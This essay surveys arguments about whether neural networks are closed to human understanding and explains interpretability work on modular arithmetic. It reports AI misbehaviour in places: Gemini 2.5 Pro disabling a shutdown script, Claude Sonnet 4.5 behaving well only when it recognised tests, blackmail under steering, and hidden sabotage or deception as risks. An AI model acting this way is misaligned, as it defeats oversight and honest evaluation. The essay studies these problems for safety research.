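He then argues from the mathematics of compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits, but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight without giving two of them the same abbreviation. The same holds at any length, so some strings cannot be shortened. If an explanation is a compressed decision, some decisions may have no explanation shorter than the whole model. The counting argument proves that incompressible strings exist, but not that an AI's decisions are among them. Most long strings are random noise, unlike a network that learns from the world.

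Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. Yampolskiy treats the explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision is correct, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. But a bank can explain why its network rejected an applicant without proving that the rejection was right. The record of the network's arithmetic already proves what the output was. Yampolskiy concedes that translating decisions into mathematical statements might not preserve what they were about.

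Yampolskiy says that another AI asking for the explanation would face the same problem, and he calls unexplainability a universal result that affects "all sufficiently complex intelligences". If he is right, the limit isn't specific to humans, so it isn't closure in McGinn's sense.

His argument from intelligence does concern humans in particular. He proposes rating an algorithm by the minimum intelligence needed to design or understand it. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he repeats his belief that this rating is independent of the usual measures of complexity, which count steps and memory. If he is right, a short, fast algorithm could require more intelligence than any human has, and more time or paper would not help.

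The evidence for such a threshold is thin, and nobody has a way to measure the minimum intelligence needed to understand an algorithm. Yampolskiy points out that parents tell small children that the stork brings babies because the children couldn't follow the truth, but those children can understand it when they are older. He also cites an American entrance exam on which applicants in mathematics average 163 on the quantitative part and applicants in history average 148. And he predicts that any concept needing an IQ above 250 is out of reach, since nobody has ever scored that high. But the exam scores reflect who applies to which courses, and an IQ score ranks people against each other. Neither measures which concepts someone could learn with good teaching and ten years of study.

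Yampolskiy offers a better comparison, with types of computer. A machine with a fixed, finite memory can't check whether the brackets match in an arbitrarily long formula, because it may have to keep track of more open brackets than it has room for, whereas a machine with unlimited memory can. He thinks people would be similarly limited compared with a superintelligence that could hold a trillion items in short-term memory. However, people can extend their memory by writing things down. He accepts that humans with infinite time would in theory belong to the same class as the superintelligence, so the barrier he describes isn't absolute, though in practice it could still stop people permanently.

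The cosmologist Martin Rees makes the more modest claim that some aspects of reality may take a "post-human intellect" to understand, just as Euclid's geometry is beyond a monkey. He makes it in *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding* (2014), whose title is the idea he wants scientists to give up. He finds it remarkable that brains that evolved on the savannah can make sense of atoms and galaxies, and sees no reason to expect such success to continue forever.

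Rees anticipates the reply that people can compute anything a machine can. He answers that computing something isn't the same as grasping it. His example is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape that comes from a short rule. To test whether a number $c$ is in the set, you start with 0, then repeatedly square the result and add $c$. If $c$ is −1, the results go 0, −1, 0, −1 and never grow, so −1 is in the set. If $c$ is 1, they go 0, 1, 2, 5, 26 and grow without limit, so 1 is not. Although anyone can learn this rule, no one could picture the shape from it alone.

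The example fits a counterintuitive theory better than one that is closed to humans. Mathematicians can state the rule, prove things about the shape and look at a computer's drawing of it. Rees's point about waves is more troubling. He says that even a computer that could solve the equations of quantum mechanics for every atom in a breaking wave would not give scientists the understanding they want. That understanding requires concepts such as turbulence, which people had to invent. Understanding a network might require a concept of this kind that people cannot invent. If nobody could teach it to them either, that would be a case of closure.

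Rees thinks people may first meet such limits in very complex systems. In the New Statesman in 2010, he suggested that complex collections of atoms, "whether brains or machines", may never understand everything about themselves. That could well be true, but it is a claim about self-knowledge and would apply to any complex thing. People who study a neural network are outside it, and they can stop, copy and change it in ways that no one can with their own brain.

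Rees thinks some key concepts may be beyond human brains "even computer-aided", according to the University of Oxford's description of one of his talks. That makes his claim a serious candidate for closure, since it concerns human minds in particular and allows them help. Deutsch takes the opposite view, and told Scientific American that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". His statement and Rees's "maybe" are both expressions of confidence. Rees names no concept that people have failed to learn, in a network or anywhere else, so he has described what closure would be like without giving a reason to think that any particular model is an example.

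### Explanation as something people do

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, question an assumption behind the other arguments, that a network contains an explanation for people to find or miss. They hold that understanding is a practical ability to work with something, which people develop by using it together. On this account, a system is explainable if it gives its users things they can inspect, change and rely on.

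They imagine a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. Staff add up a score:

$$s = 1.0\,(\text{abnormal ECG}) + 1.0\,(\text{raised troponin}) + 0.5\,(\text{over 65}) - 1.0\,(\text{clear non-cardiac cause})$$

Each item counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it isn't, and a patient with a score of 2 or more goes to the front. A patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG scores 1.5. If a blood test then shows high troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, the score rises to 2.5, and any nurse can explain why the decision changed.

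Later the clinic adds a chatbot. It gives sensible reasons, but when a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result were different, it answers that this depends on the overall picture. The staff could resubmit the case with a different troponin result and check whether the chatbot's answer changes, but they would learn only about that patient and wouldn't have a rule they could rely on for the next.

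In another of their examples, a clinic's screen starts calling ticket numbers out of order. An AI assistant explains that it has put patients with more serious symptoms first, but people keep arguing. A clerk then announces that there has been a bus accident, the next two calls will be emergencies, and the normal order will resume afterwards, and everyone sits down. Pafla and colleagues consider the objection that the assistant simply needed more information, such as news of the accident. They agree that this might help, but only by making the assistant more of a participant in what was happening in the room.

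The example shows that a list of reasons can fail to help the people who need an explanation, but not that the list was false or that there was nothing to learn about how the assistant chose its order. An engineer investigating a suspected bias in that order would need the kind of account that was useless to the people in the waiting room. Pafla and colleagues accept something like this, limiting their claim to everyday use of open-ended chatbots and saying that internal methods can help experts who build and repair models.

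Pafla and colleagues also raise an objection that would affect the experts. To make a model readable, researchers replace it with a simplified stand-in and group its features under labels such as "Texas". The paper warns that people may put their own categories into the stand-in and then mistake them for discoveries about the model. This danger is real, as the BERT neuron shows. But researchers can check a label by experiment, as they did when they swapped the Texas features for the California ones, because choosing the labels doesn't let them choose how the model's answer will change.

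*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on computer vision, supports the practical half of the complaint. Fel and his colleagues tested saliency maps and similar methods with real users. The methods revealed biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. Fel took this as a reason to improve them. Saliency maps show only which parts of an image affect a model's output, so he developed a way to extract the concepts the model uses there. He also trained models to imitate human explanations, and the models became more accurate.

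If Pafla and colleagues are right about chatbots, people lack a dependable way to work with them, but designers could provide one. Pafla and colleagues suggest that larger models may become explainable, in their sense, when systems include records or intermediate steps that users can edit. Because a redesign could remove this barrier, it isn't cognitive closure. The barrier concerns what users can do with the system, so it also doesn't make the theory of the network counterintuitive or too long to survey. Only the worry about imported categories could imply a permanent limit, and that limit would apply to any interpreter with categories, including another AI.

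## The case that partial understanding is the right aim

Some researchers and philosophers think the question "can people understand this network?" has no answer until someone says how precise the explanation has to be and what it is for. On this view, people may understand a model well enough to change one of its behaviors but not nearly well enough to guarantee that it has no dangerous ones. Many optimists and pessimists instead treat the question as a yes-or-no one.

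### How precise does an explanation have to be?

In *Dmitry's Koan* (Vaintrob, 2025), the interpretability researcher Dmitry Vaintrob argues that people can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision".

He illustrates this with two extremes that he calls silly. At one end is an n-gram model, a table that predicts the next token from the last two or three by counting how often each continuation occurred in some text. Researchers compare it with a language model by measuring the loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that a model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the loss is 11 for an untrained network, 3.5 for the table and 2 for the trained network. Then the table accounts for

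$$\frac{11 - 3.5}{11 - 2} \approx 83\%$$

of the improvement that training produced. These numbers are only illustrative, but Vaintrob reports that n-grams really do account for almost all of the improvement in a large Llama model. Nobody would say that the table explains Llama, since it predicts text less well than GPT-1, OpenAI's small model of 2018. In the example, the table typically gives the right token $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$ times less probability than the trained network does. Over a 20-token sentence, those factors multiply to about ten trillion.

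At the other extreme, an explanation would have to cover every accident of training. Vaintrob argues that networks often have spare capacity, which they can use to memorise individual examples. Each memorised example lowers the training loss slightly, so even requiring an explanation of everything useful is too much. Counting only what is useful on new text doesn't help much. If a few dozen fans quote the same line of obscure fan fiction online, the line will probably appear in both the training and test text, and a circuit that stores it will count as useful.

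His remedy is to study worse versions of the same network. Researchers choose a loss between those of the untrained and finished networks, find the training snapshot with that loss, and check whether it already contains the mechanism they have proposed. If it does, the mechanism belongs to the coarse picture of the network. This method works only if neighbouring snapshots use similar mechanisms, and it requires snapshots that developers often don't publish.

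Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the interpreter must also choose a measure of precision. Average loss suits someone who wants to know what a model does most of the time, but not someone worried about rare disasters, because they hardly change the average.

Anyone who claims that a network is closed to human minds therefore needs to say how precise an explanation they mean. At the finest precision, people may be unable to explain every accident of training, but that limit would apply to any kind of mind.

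### The interpreter's concepts and goals

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the best explanation depends on who wants it, partly because people start with different concepts and so find different explanations easy to follow. People also have different goals. Someone who wants to monitor or steer a model may be satisfied with a rough account, but a guarantee about its behaviour requires a much more exact one.

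Researchers' assumptions also affect what they find. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that the network's activations are sums of a few patterns. Some versions keep only the strongest patterns, which amounts to assuming that weak activations seldom matter. Researchers may have evidence for such assumptions, or they may make them because the results are easier to read, which is a sensible reason but isn't evidence about the network.

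The neuroscientist Jessica Thompson similarly argues in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021) that whether something is a "black box" depends on the question. A network is completely transparent to someone who asks what function it computes, but may be opaque to someone who asks why it confuses wolves with dogs. Thompson also holds that whether an explanation is true doesn't depend on the reader's skills. That seems right, because an interpreter's purpose determines how much detail an explanation should include, but not whether it is true.

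Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, discusses a Jorge Luis Borges story in which cartographers make a map as large as the empire, and later generations find it useless. Demichelis concludes that complete transparency is a vain hope and that people can rely only on partial interpretations. The story does show that a useful explanation leaves out some details, but not that people can never learn them, since they can always draw a more detailed map of one province.

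### Explanations that are false in detail

Like de Regt, the philosopher Catherine Elgin thinks that understanding doesn't require truth. In her book *True Enough* (2017), she uses the term "felicitous falsehoods" for false explanations that give understanding. A standard example is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature by treating its molecules as points that take up no space and don't attract each other. No real gas is like this, but at room temperature and atmospheric pressure the law is accurate to within about 0.1% for nitrogen, and it draws attention to what gases have in common. At a thousand times that pressure, it is wrong by a factor of about two because the molecules take up much of the space.

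Will Fleisher, another philosopher, applied this idea to AI in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). He defended tools such as LIME, which explains a single decision by fitting a much simpler model to the network's behaviour on similar inputs. In an example that Demichelis retells, an image network learned to associate wolves with snow because the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. LIME can show that the snow drove a particular decision. Critics object that the simple model works completely differently from the network, so its explanations are rationalisations. Fleisher replies that the ideal gas law also misrepresents gases, and that people understand them better because of it.

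His reply answers the claim that every false model is useless, but the comparison with gases has a weakness. Physicists know roughly when and why the ideal gas law fails, whereas people who use LIME usually don't know how much an input can change before the simple model becomes unreliable. Some false explanations also aren't idealisations. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it had carried the 1 didn't simplify what the network did, because no step in the network resembled carrying.

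Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that people worry too much about how models work internally. She thinks that what scientists can learn about the world from a model depends mainly on the strength of the evidence connecting the model to its subject. She compares two opaque networks, one that classifies skin lesions and one that supposedly detects people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. The first can add to doctors' understanding because they already have plenty of evidence linking the appearance of a lesion to cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence that faces reveal orientation, and the second network may have picked up on grooming or the choice of photograph. Reading its weights would not supply the missing evidence about people.

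This is a good argument about skin cancer, but it doesn't carry over to questions about the network itself. Whether a model behaves differently during tests is a question about its inner workings, and no outside evidence could entirely replace knowledge of them.

### When better predictions bring less understanding

Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that greater accuracy can come with less understanding. If she is right, a partial explanation may be more than an unfinished one. Her example is the software that turns recordings from the brain's motor cortex into movements of a cursor or robotic arm.

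For almost three decades, researchers used a simple method for this. They assumed that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires fastest when the person or animal intends to move that way. The software then adds up arrows:

$$\hat{d} = \sum_i (r_i - b_i)\, p_i$$

where $r_i$ is the firing rate of neuron $i$, $b_i$ is its resting rate, and $p_i$ is an arrow of length one in its preferred direction. Suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, and their rates differ from rest by 8, 6, −8 and −6. The arrows add up to 16 to the right and 12 upwards, so the cursor moves at about 37° above horizontal.

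The method also assumes that the preferred directions are spread evenly. If two more of the recorded neurons preferred right, the total would be 32 to the right and 12 upwards, and the same intention would produce a movement at 21°. Neuroscientists now think that both this assumption and the assumed relation between direction and firing rate are false. The method still worked surprisingly well in live use, partly because the brain compensated for the uneven spread. Later software predicts movements better but is harder to understand.

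Chirimuuta points out that the newer models predict better because they represent the relationships in the data more accurately. If they also give scientists less understanding, the most accurate representation isn't always the one that people understand best. Like Elgin, she concludes that understanding doesn't require literal truth.

The trade-off may be temporary, though. Chirimuuta accepts de Regt's view that intelligibility depends on scientists' skills, and Thompson expects networks to become more intelligible as researchers develop better questions and tools. Thompson also warns against preferring a theory because it is easy to understand. If the truth is complicated, a fixed preference for simplicity will not help researchers find it.

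### The pragmatic turn at Google DeepMind

In late 2025 one of the main interpretability teams, at Google DeepMind, gave up on complete reverse engineering, the attempt to recover everything a network's algorithms do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team now picks a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and tries whatever might solve it, starting with the simplest methods. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

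Disappointing progress was part of the reason. Sparse autoencoders still reproduce activations with significant error, and the team sees no sign of eliminating it. Networks also compensate for parts researchers disable, which hides what those parts did. Models increasingly work over many steps and use outside tools, which makes the algorithm researchers would have to recover much more complicated.

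The team also thinks it had been measuring the wrong thing. It spent much of 2024 making autoencoders reproduce activations more closely without knowing how close was close enough. It learned more from "proxy tasks", its term for objective tests on current models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones. For example, the researchers had predicted that a classifier built from readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

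In one investigation, researchers didn't need to look inside the model to explain its behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that the computer would shut it down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when it had been told to allow the shutdown. This looked like a desire for self-preservation, but when the researchers read the model's written reasoning, they found that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. Once they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

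None of this is good evidence that networks are beyond human understanding. Google DeepMind says it can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time and investment. It wants results within about ten years, and particularly values work that could produce them within two to five. Someone could accept that strategy and still think people will fully understand networks in fifty years.

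Some critics think the strategy will delay that understanding. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical benefits of their theories before inventing them. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that methods that look inside a model take more resources than other methods but have to beat them on the same tests, so researchers will keep whatever performs best, whether or not it taught them anything. The team answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one such task, some researchers give a model a hidden goal and others try to discover it.

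### The case for still aiming at full understanding

A few days after the Google DeepMind team's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he presented as his personal opinion. He compares partial methods to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works, with no idea when it will break again. Gao thinks that future systems will be very different from current ones, and that researchers therefore need to know why a method works to judge whether it will keep working.

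Gao also argues that full understanding is a specific enough goal to measure. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with those their explanation predicts and check whether the model still performs well. They can also remove everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. He admits that existing methods score zero on the strictest tests of this kind, but he takes that as a reason to improve the methods.

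His main evidence of progress comes from models trained with most of their weights set to zero, described in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). A 2022 circuit for one simple language task involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. In the new models, Gao says, half a dozen channels and neurons can explain behaviours of similar complexity. The result shows that small networks built to be readable can have short explanations, but not that existing large ones do. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls the approach "a very ambitious bet".

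Earlier that year, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had set out a similar hope in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) for an "MRI for AI" that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

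That goal requires much less than a complete account of a model, just as doctors can find a tumour without understanding the whole brain. Amodei himself says progress is not all-or-nothing. He and the Google DeepMind team disagree more about how far partial understanding can go than about whether it is useful. In a podcast quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he sees no realistic world in which people understand enough to give the robust guarantees some want.

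### Steering a behaviour that researchers have already seen

The Google DeepMind team's favourite example is work by Anthropic researchers on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before releasing the model, Anthropic ran its usual tests for harmful behaviour, and the rate of such behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

The researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising a test. To do this, they compared the activations for just two contrasting prompts. In symbols, if the activations are $h_{\text{test}}$ for a prompt that suggests a test and $h_{\text{real}}$ for one that suggests ordinary use, then

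$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the model's activations during the safety test, $h'$ is what the researchers replace them with, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With this vector subtracted, the model behaved badly about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders, despite years of work, didn't do better than this subtraction.

The rough explanation was enough to show that the 0% was misleading, even though nobody knew how the model recognised a test or what else the vector affected. It is much weaker support for 8% as the true rate, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of tests and may have had side effects. Google DeepMind also reports that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to blackmail anyone. So vectors that seemed equally good by one measure led to different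 estimates of how the model would behave, and choosing between them would take a better explanation.

### Ruling out a behaviour that nobody has seen

Suppose a company wants to know that a model will never deliberately sabotage its users' work. If the model does this on a fraction $p$ of requests, the chance of seeing no sabotage in $n$ random tests is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After a million clean tests, the company could be fairly confident that the rate is below three in a million, but that still allows up to 3,000 cases in a billion requests. Even this assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model can't tell them apart from it.

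Looking inside the model ought to help, but a partial explanation may miss the part that matters. Researchers usually explain what a network does on ordinary inputs. A mechanism that is active only after a rare trigger contributes nothing on those inputs, so an explanation could account for all of them perfectly and still omit it. The researchers' assumptions can make this worse, for example if their tool discards weak activations that are an early sign of the mechanism. Demichelis repeats a legend that soldiers under the writer Alfred Korzybski died in the First World War because their map, which could have been accurate in every other respect, didn't show a machine gun.

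Amodei describes an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and others had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but those teams knew there was a flaw and could stop once they found it. A team that finds nothing has to decide when it has looked hard enough.

A commenter on Gao's post argues that this would stop ambitious researchers too. To answer even one question about a model perfectly, they would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer, which requires all the detail the explanation was supposed to leave out. Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether there might be a good explanation for every small region of inputs but none for the whole. An atlas is similar, because no single flat map can show the whole Earth without distortion. The maps in an atlas agree where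 they overlap, but nobody knows whether explanations of a network would.

The first commenter's argument is too strong as a general rule, because people can often rule out one kind of behaviour by knowing one fact about a system. For example, if a program restricts a model's replies to "yes" and "no", people don't need to read the weights to know that it won't write a computer virus. Deception is harder to rule out because honest and deceptive answers are both text, so there may be no simple restriction that blocks only the deceptive ones. People would have to recognise deception inside the model in whatever form it takes. If that form depended on a concept that no human could learn, a rough explanation would not be enough, and the model would be closed to human minds in an important respect.

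## A counterintuitive mechanism that people worked out: addition by trigonometry

Nobody has yet shown that a model depends on a concept that people could never learn, but researchers have found mechanisms that people would probably never have guessed. The best-studied one is in a small network that uses trigonometry to add whole numbers. The people who discovered it described it precisely enough to test most of its steps.

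### A network that learned to add on a circle

In modular addition, the total starts again from 0 whenever it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. Clocks do this with a modulus of 12, so a three-hour meeting that begins at 10 ends at 1. With a modulus of 113, 50 + 80 equals 17, because 130 − 113 = 17.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer (a network with attention layers, like those in language models) to add two numbers modulo 113. The network had one layer and 512 neurons, and it saw 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums in training. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 51 comes after 50.

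The network soon got all the training sums right but still failed on sums it hadn't been trained on. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking", and it meant that the network had learned some kind of rule.

The rule that Nanda and colleagues found treats each number as a position on a circle. If 113 positions are spread evenly around the circle, 50 is at 159.3° and 80 is at 254.9°. The two angles add up to 414.2°, which is a full turn plus 54.2°, the position of 17. Dropping the full turn is the same as subtracting 113 from the sum of 50 and 80.

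The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, which are its horizontal and vertical coordinates, and not as an angle. To get the coordinates of the sum, it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

For 50 and 80, the first identity gives (−0.9354)(−0.2611) − (0.3536)(−0.9653) = 0.2442 + 0.3413 = 0.5855, which is the cosine of 54.2°.

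The network then scores every candidate answer $c$ from 0 to 112 by how close its position is to that of the sum:

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

The right answer always scores 1. The frequency $k$ is the number of times the positions go round the circle as the numbers run from 0 to 113. In the example above, $k$ was 1.

### Why one circle is not enough

With $k = 1$, the right answer, 17, scores 1, barely more than the wrong answer 18, which scores 0.998. When a network turns scores into probabilities, each extra point multiplies a candidate's probability by about 2.7. To make 17 a hundred times as likely as 18, the network would have to multiply all its scores by about 3,000.

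With $k = 5$, neighbouring numbers are five times as far apart, and the score for 18 drops to 0.962. But the numbers now go round the circle five times, which brings other numbers close together. For example, 62 is now next to 17 and scores 0.998. Changing the frequency only changes which wrong answers are hard to rule out, because 113 points on a circle always have close neighbours.

Adding up the scores from several circles solves this, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. Nanda and colleagues found that their network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, some of the scores for 50 + 80 would be:

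| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 62 | −0.89 | 0.93 | −0.47 | −0.15 | −0.26 | −0.8 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

33 and 1 tie for the highest score among the wrong answers, and the right answer, 17, scores at least 2.4 points higher. Doubling the scores would be enough to make 17 a hundred times as likely as any other answer. The real network weights the frequencies somewhat differently, but the principle is the same.

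### How the researchers tested it

The first clue was in the table of vectors that the network uses to represent the numbers. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to this table, a standard method for breaking a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had more than negligible strength, and later parts of the network used five of those six.

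They then checked whether the neurons produced the ten quantities the formula required, the cosine and sine of the sum at each of the five frequencies. The predicted waves explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in each quantity. The full formula, with one fitted weight per frequency, explained 95% of the variation in the network's roughly 1.4 million final scores, one for every candidate answer to every sum.

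A close fit can be a coincidence, so the most convincing tests altered the network. The researchers measured how each change affected the network's loss, or prediction error. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. Blocking the ten quantities raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, worse than guessing at random among 113 answers (about 4.73).

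They also examined individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity. When the researchers replaced those neurons' outputs with the formula's predictions, the loss rose by only 3%, and accuracy didn't change.

The account therefore matches the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, though not completely. About one neuron in six didn't fit the formula that well. Because the account performs better than the network, it also leaves out something the network does, even if that is only noise. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, add that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate the exact trigonometric operations that turn the coordinates of two numbers into those of their sum.

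### A strange theory that people could use

The account also explained why the network's accuracy on new sums jumped suddenly, at the end of a slow process. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network performed at each stage of training with only the five frequencies, and how well it performed without them. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the trigonometric mechanism gradually formed while accuracy on new sums stayed low. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

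Other researchers have since used the mechanism to design networks. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reduces a network's freedom to memorise, so that it should learn the trigonometric solution directly. The mechanism seemed odd at first, but it is not closed to human understanding, because people can state it, test it and use it.

The mechanism also seems less odd with practice. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the sines and cosines carry out a simpler idea, which is to represent numbers as rotations and combine the rotations. Anyone who can read a clock can follow this idea. In Vlerick and Boudry's terms, people have the true theory and can also grasp it once they think of it as a clock.

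This makes it a fairly easy case, though. Mathematicians had known the identities and Fourier's method for generations, so the researchers only had to recognise them in an unexpected place. The result doesn't show that people could learn a concept they had never had.

Modular multiplication shows how easily a mechanism can look more complicated than it is. For some time, networks trained on it seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier and less readable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this appearance came from using a version of the Fourier transform suited to addition. With the version suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out and the neurons fall into neat groups.

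The network turns multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. With a modulus of 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 3 is the first power of 3 and 6 is the third, so 3 and 6 can be multiplied by adding the exponents 1 and 3 to get 4. The fourth power of 3 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, and so does 3 × 6 = 18. Exponents that reach 6 start again from 0, so the network can add them on a circle as before. Someone who had seen only the earlier analysis might have concluded that humans could not understand the mechanism, when the problem was the choice of tool.

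### The clock and the pizza

A network can also give the right answers, and arrange its numbers in circles, without using the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks on addition modulo 59. One was a standard transformer. The other had an attention layer that always gave both numbers the same weight, so it could not use attention to multiply. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, but only the standard one added the angles, a method Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm.

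The other network used the pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers, inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 from the center, as does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 10 and 6 lies in the direction of 8, opposite 2. All three pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible total has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to. The region around each line looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices.

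This method has a weakness that the clock algorithm lacks. The numbers 11 and 5 also add up to 4, but they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which is on every line. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite. The network makes up for this by using several circles. It was right 33% of the time with only one circle and 91% of the time with three.

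The weakness also gives the algorithm away, because the scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are:

$$\text{score}(c) = \left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{59}\right)\right| \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{59}\right)$$

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the clock formula. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the second network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

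The 75% might have looked like decent support for the wrong algorithm if there had been no rival to compare it with. A researcher who stopped after finding the circles would also have got it wrong, since both networks had them. Zhong and colleagues noticed the difference by checking how each network's scores responded to small changes in the two inputs. In the pizza network, both inputs had almost exactly the same effect, which the clock algorithm doesn't allow.

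Small changes to a network's width or the strength of its attention can switch it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks run several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm at once, and others place the numbers on a line or a more complicated curve. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies all these variants. The basic idea turns up in very different systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric identities in a network that gives its answers as images.

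None of these algorithms is especially hard to understand once somebody has explained it. But people who understand one network can't assume they understand the next, even if it does the same task perfectly.

### Two explanations of how a network combines shuffles

Researchers have also disagreed about a single kind of network, one trained to combine shuffles. Five cards can be in 120 orders, so there are 120 ways to shuffle them, and doing one shuffle after another has the same effect as some third shuffle. Given the first two, the network has to name the third. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), a later study of this task, notes that the test questions are new combinations of familiar shuffles, so a network can generalise only by learning the rule.

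In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. The network then scores each candidate answer by multiplying this result by the matrix that undoes the candidate and adding up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is highest when the two matrices cancel out.

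The proposal is attractive because it includes modular addition as a special case, in which the matrices are rotations and the sum of the diagonal is $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/113)$, twice the clock score. It also did well in tests, where two of the available sets of matrices explained about 85% of the variation in the network's scores, and keeping only that part reduced the loss by 70%. Different networks used different sets, so Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general method but not its details.

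Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment exactly in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. In their account, most of the neurons detect facts about the combined shuffle, such as whether the card in fifth place ends up in first place, rather than multiplying matrices.

Checking this requires only the place where the first shuffle sends the fifth card and the place that the second shuffle brings to the front. The card ends up first exactly when these places match. In one of Stander and colleagues' examples, a neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the first shuffle, depending on where the fifth card goes, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the second, depending on which place moves to the front. The two numbers cancel out only if the places match. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of starting and final places, and the answers together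 identify the combined shuffle.

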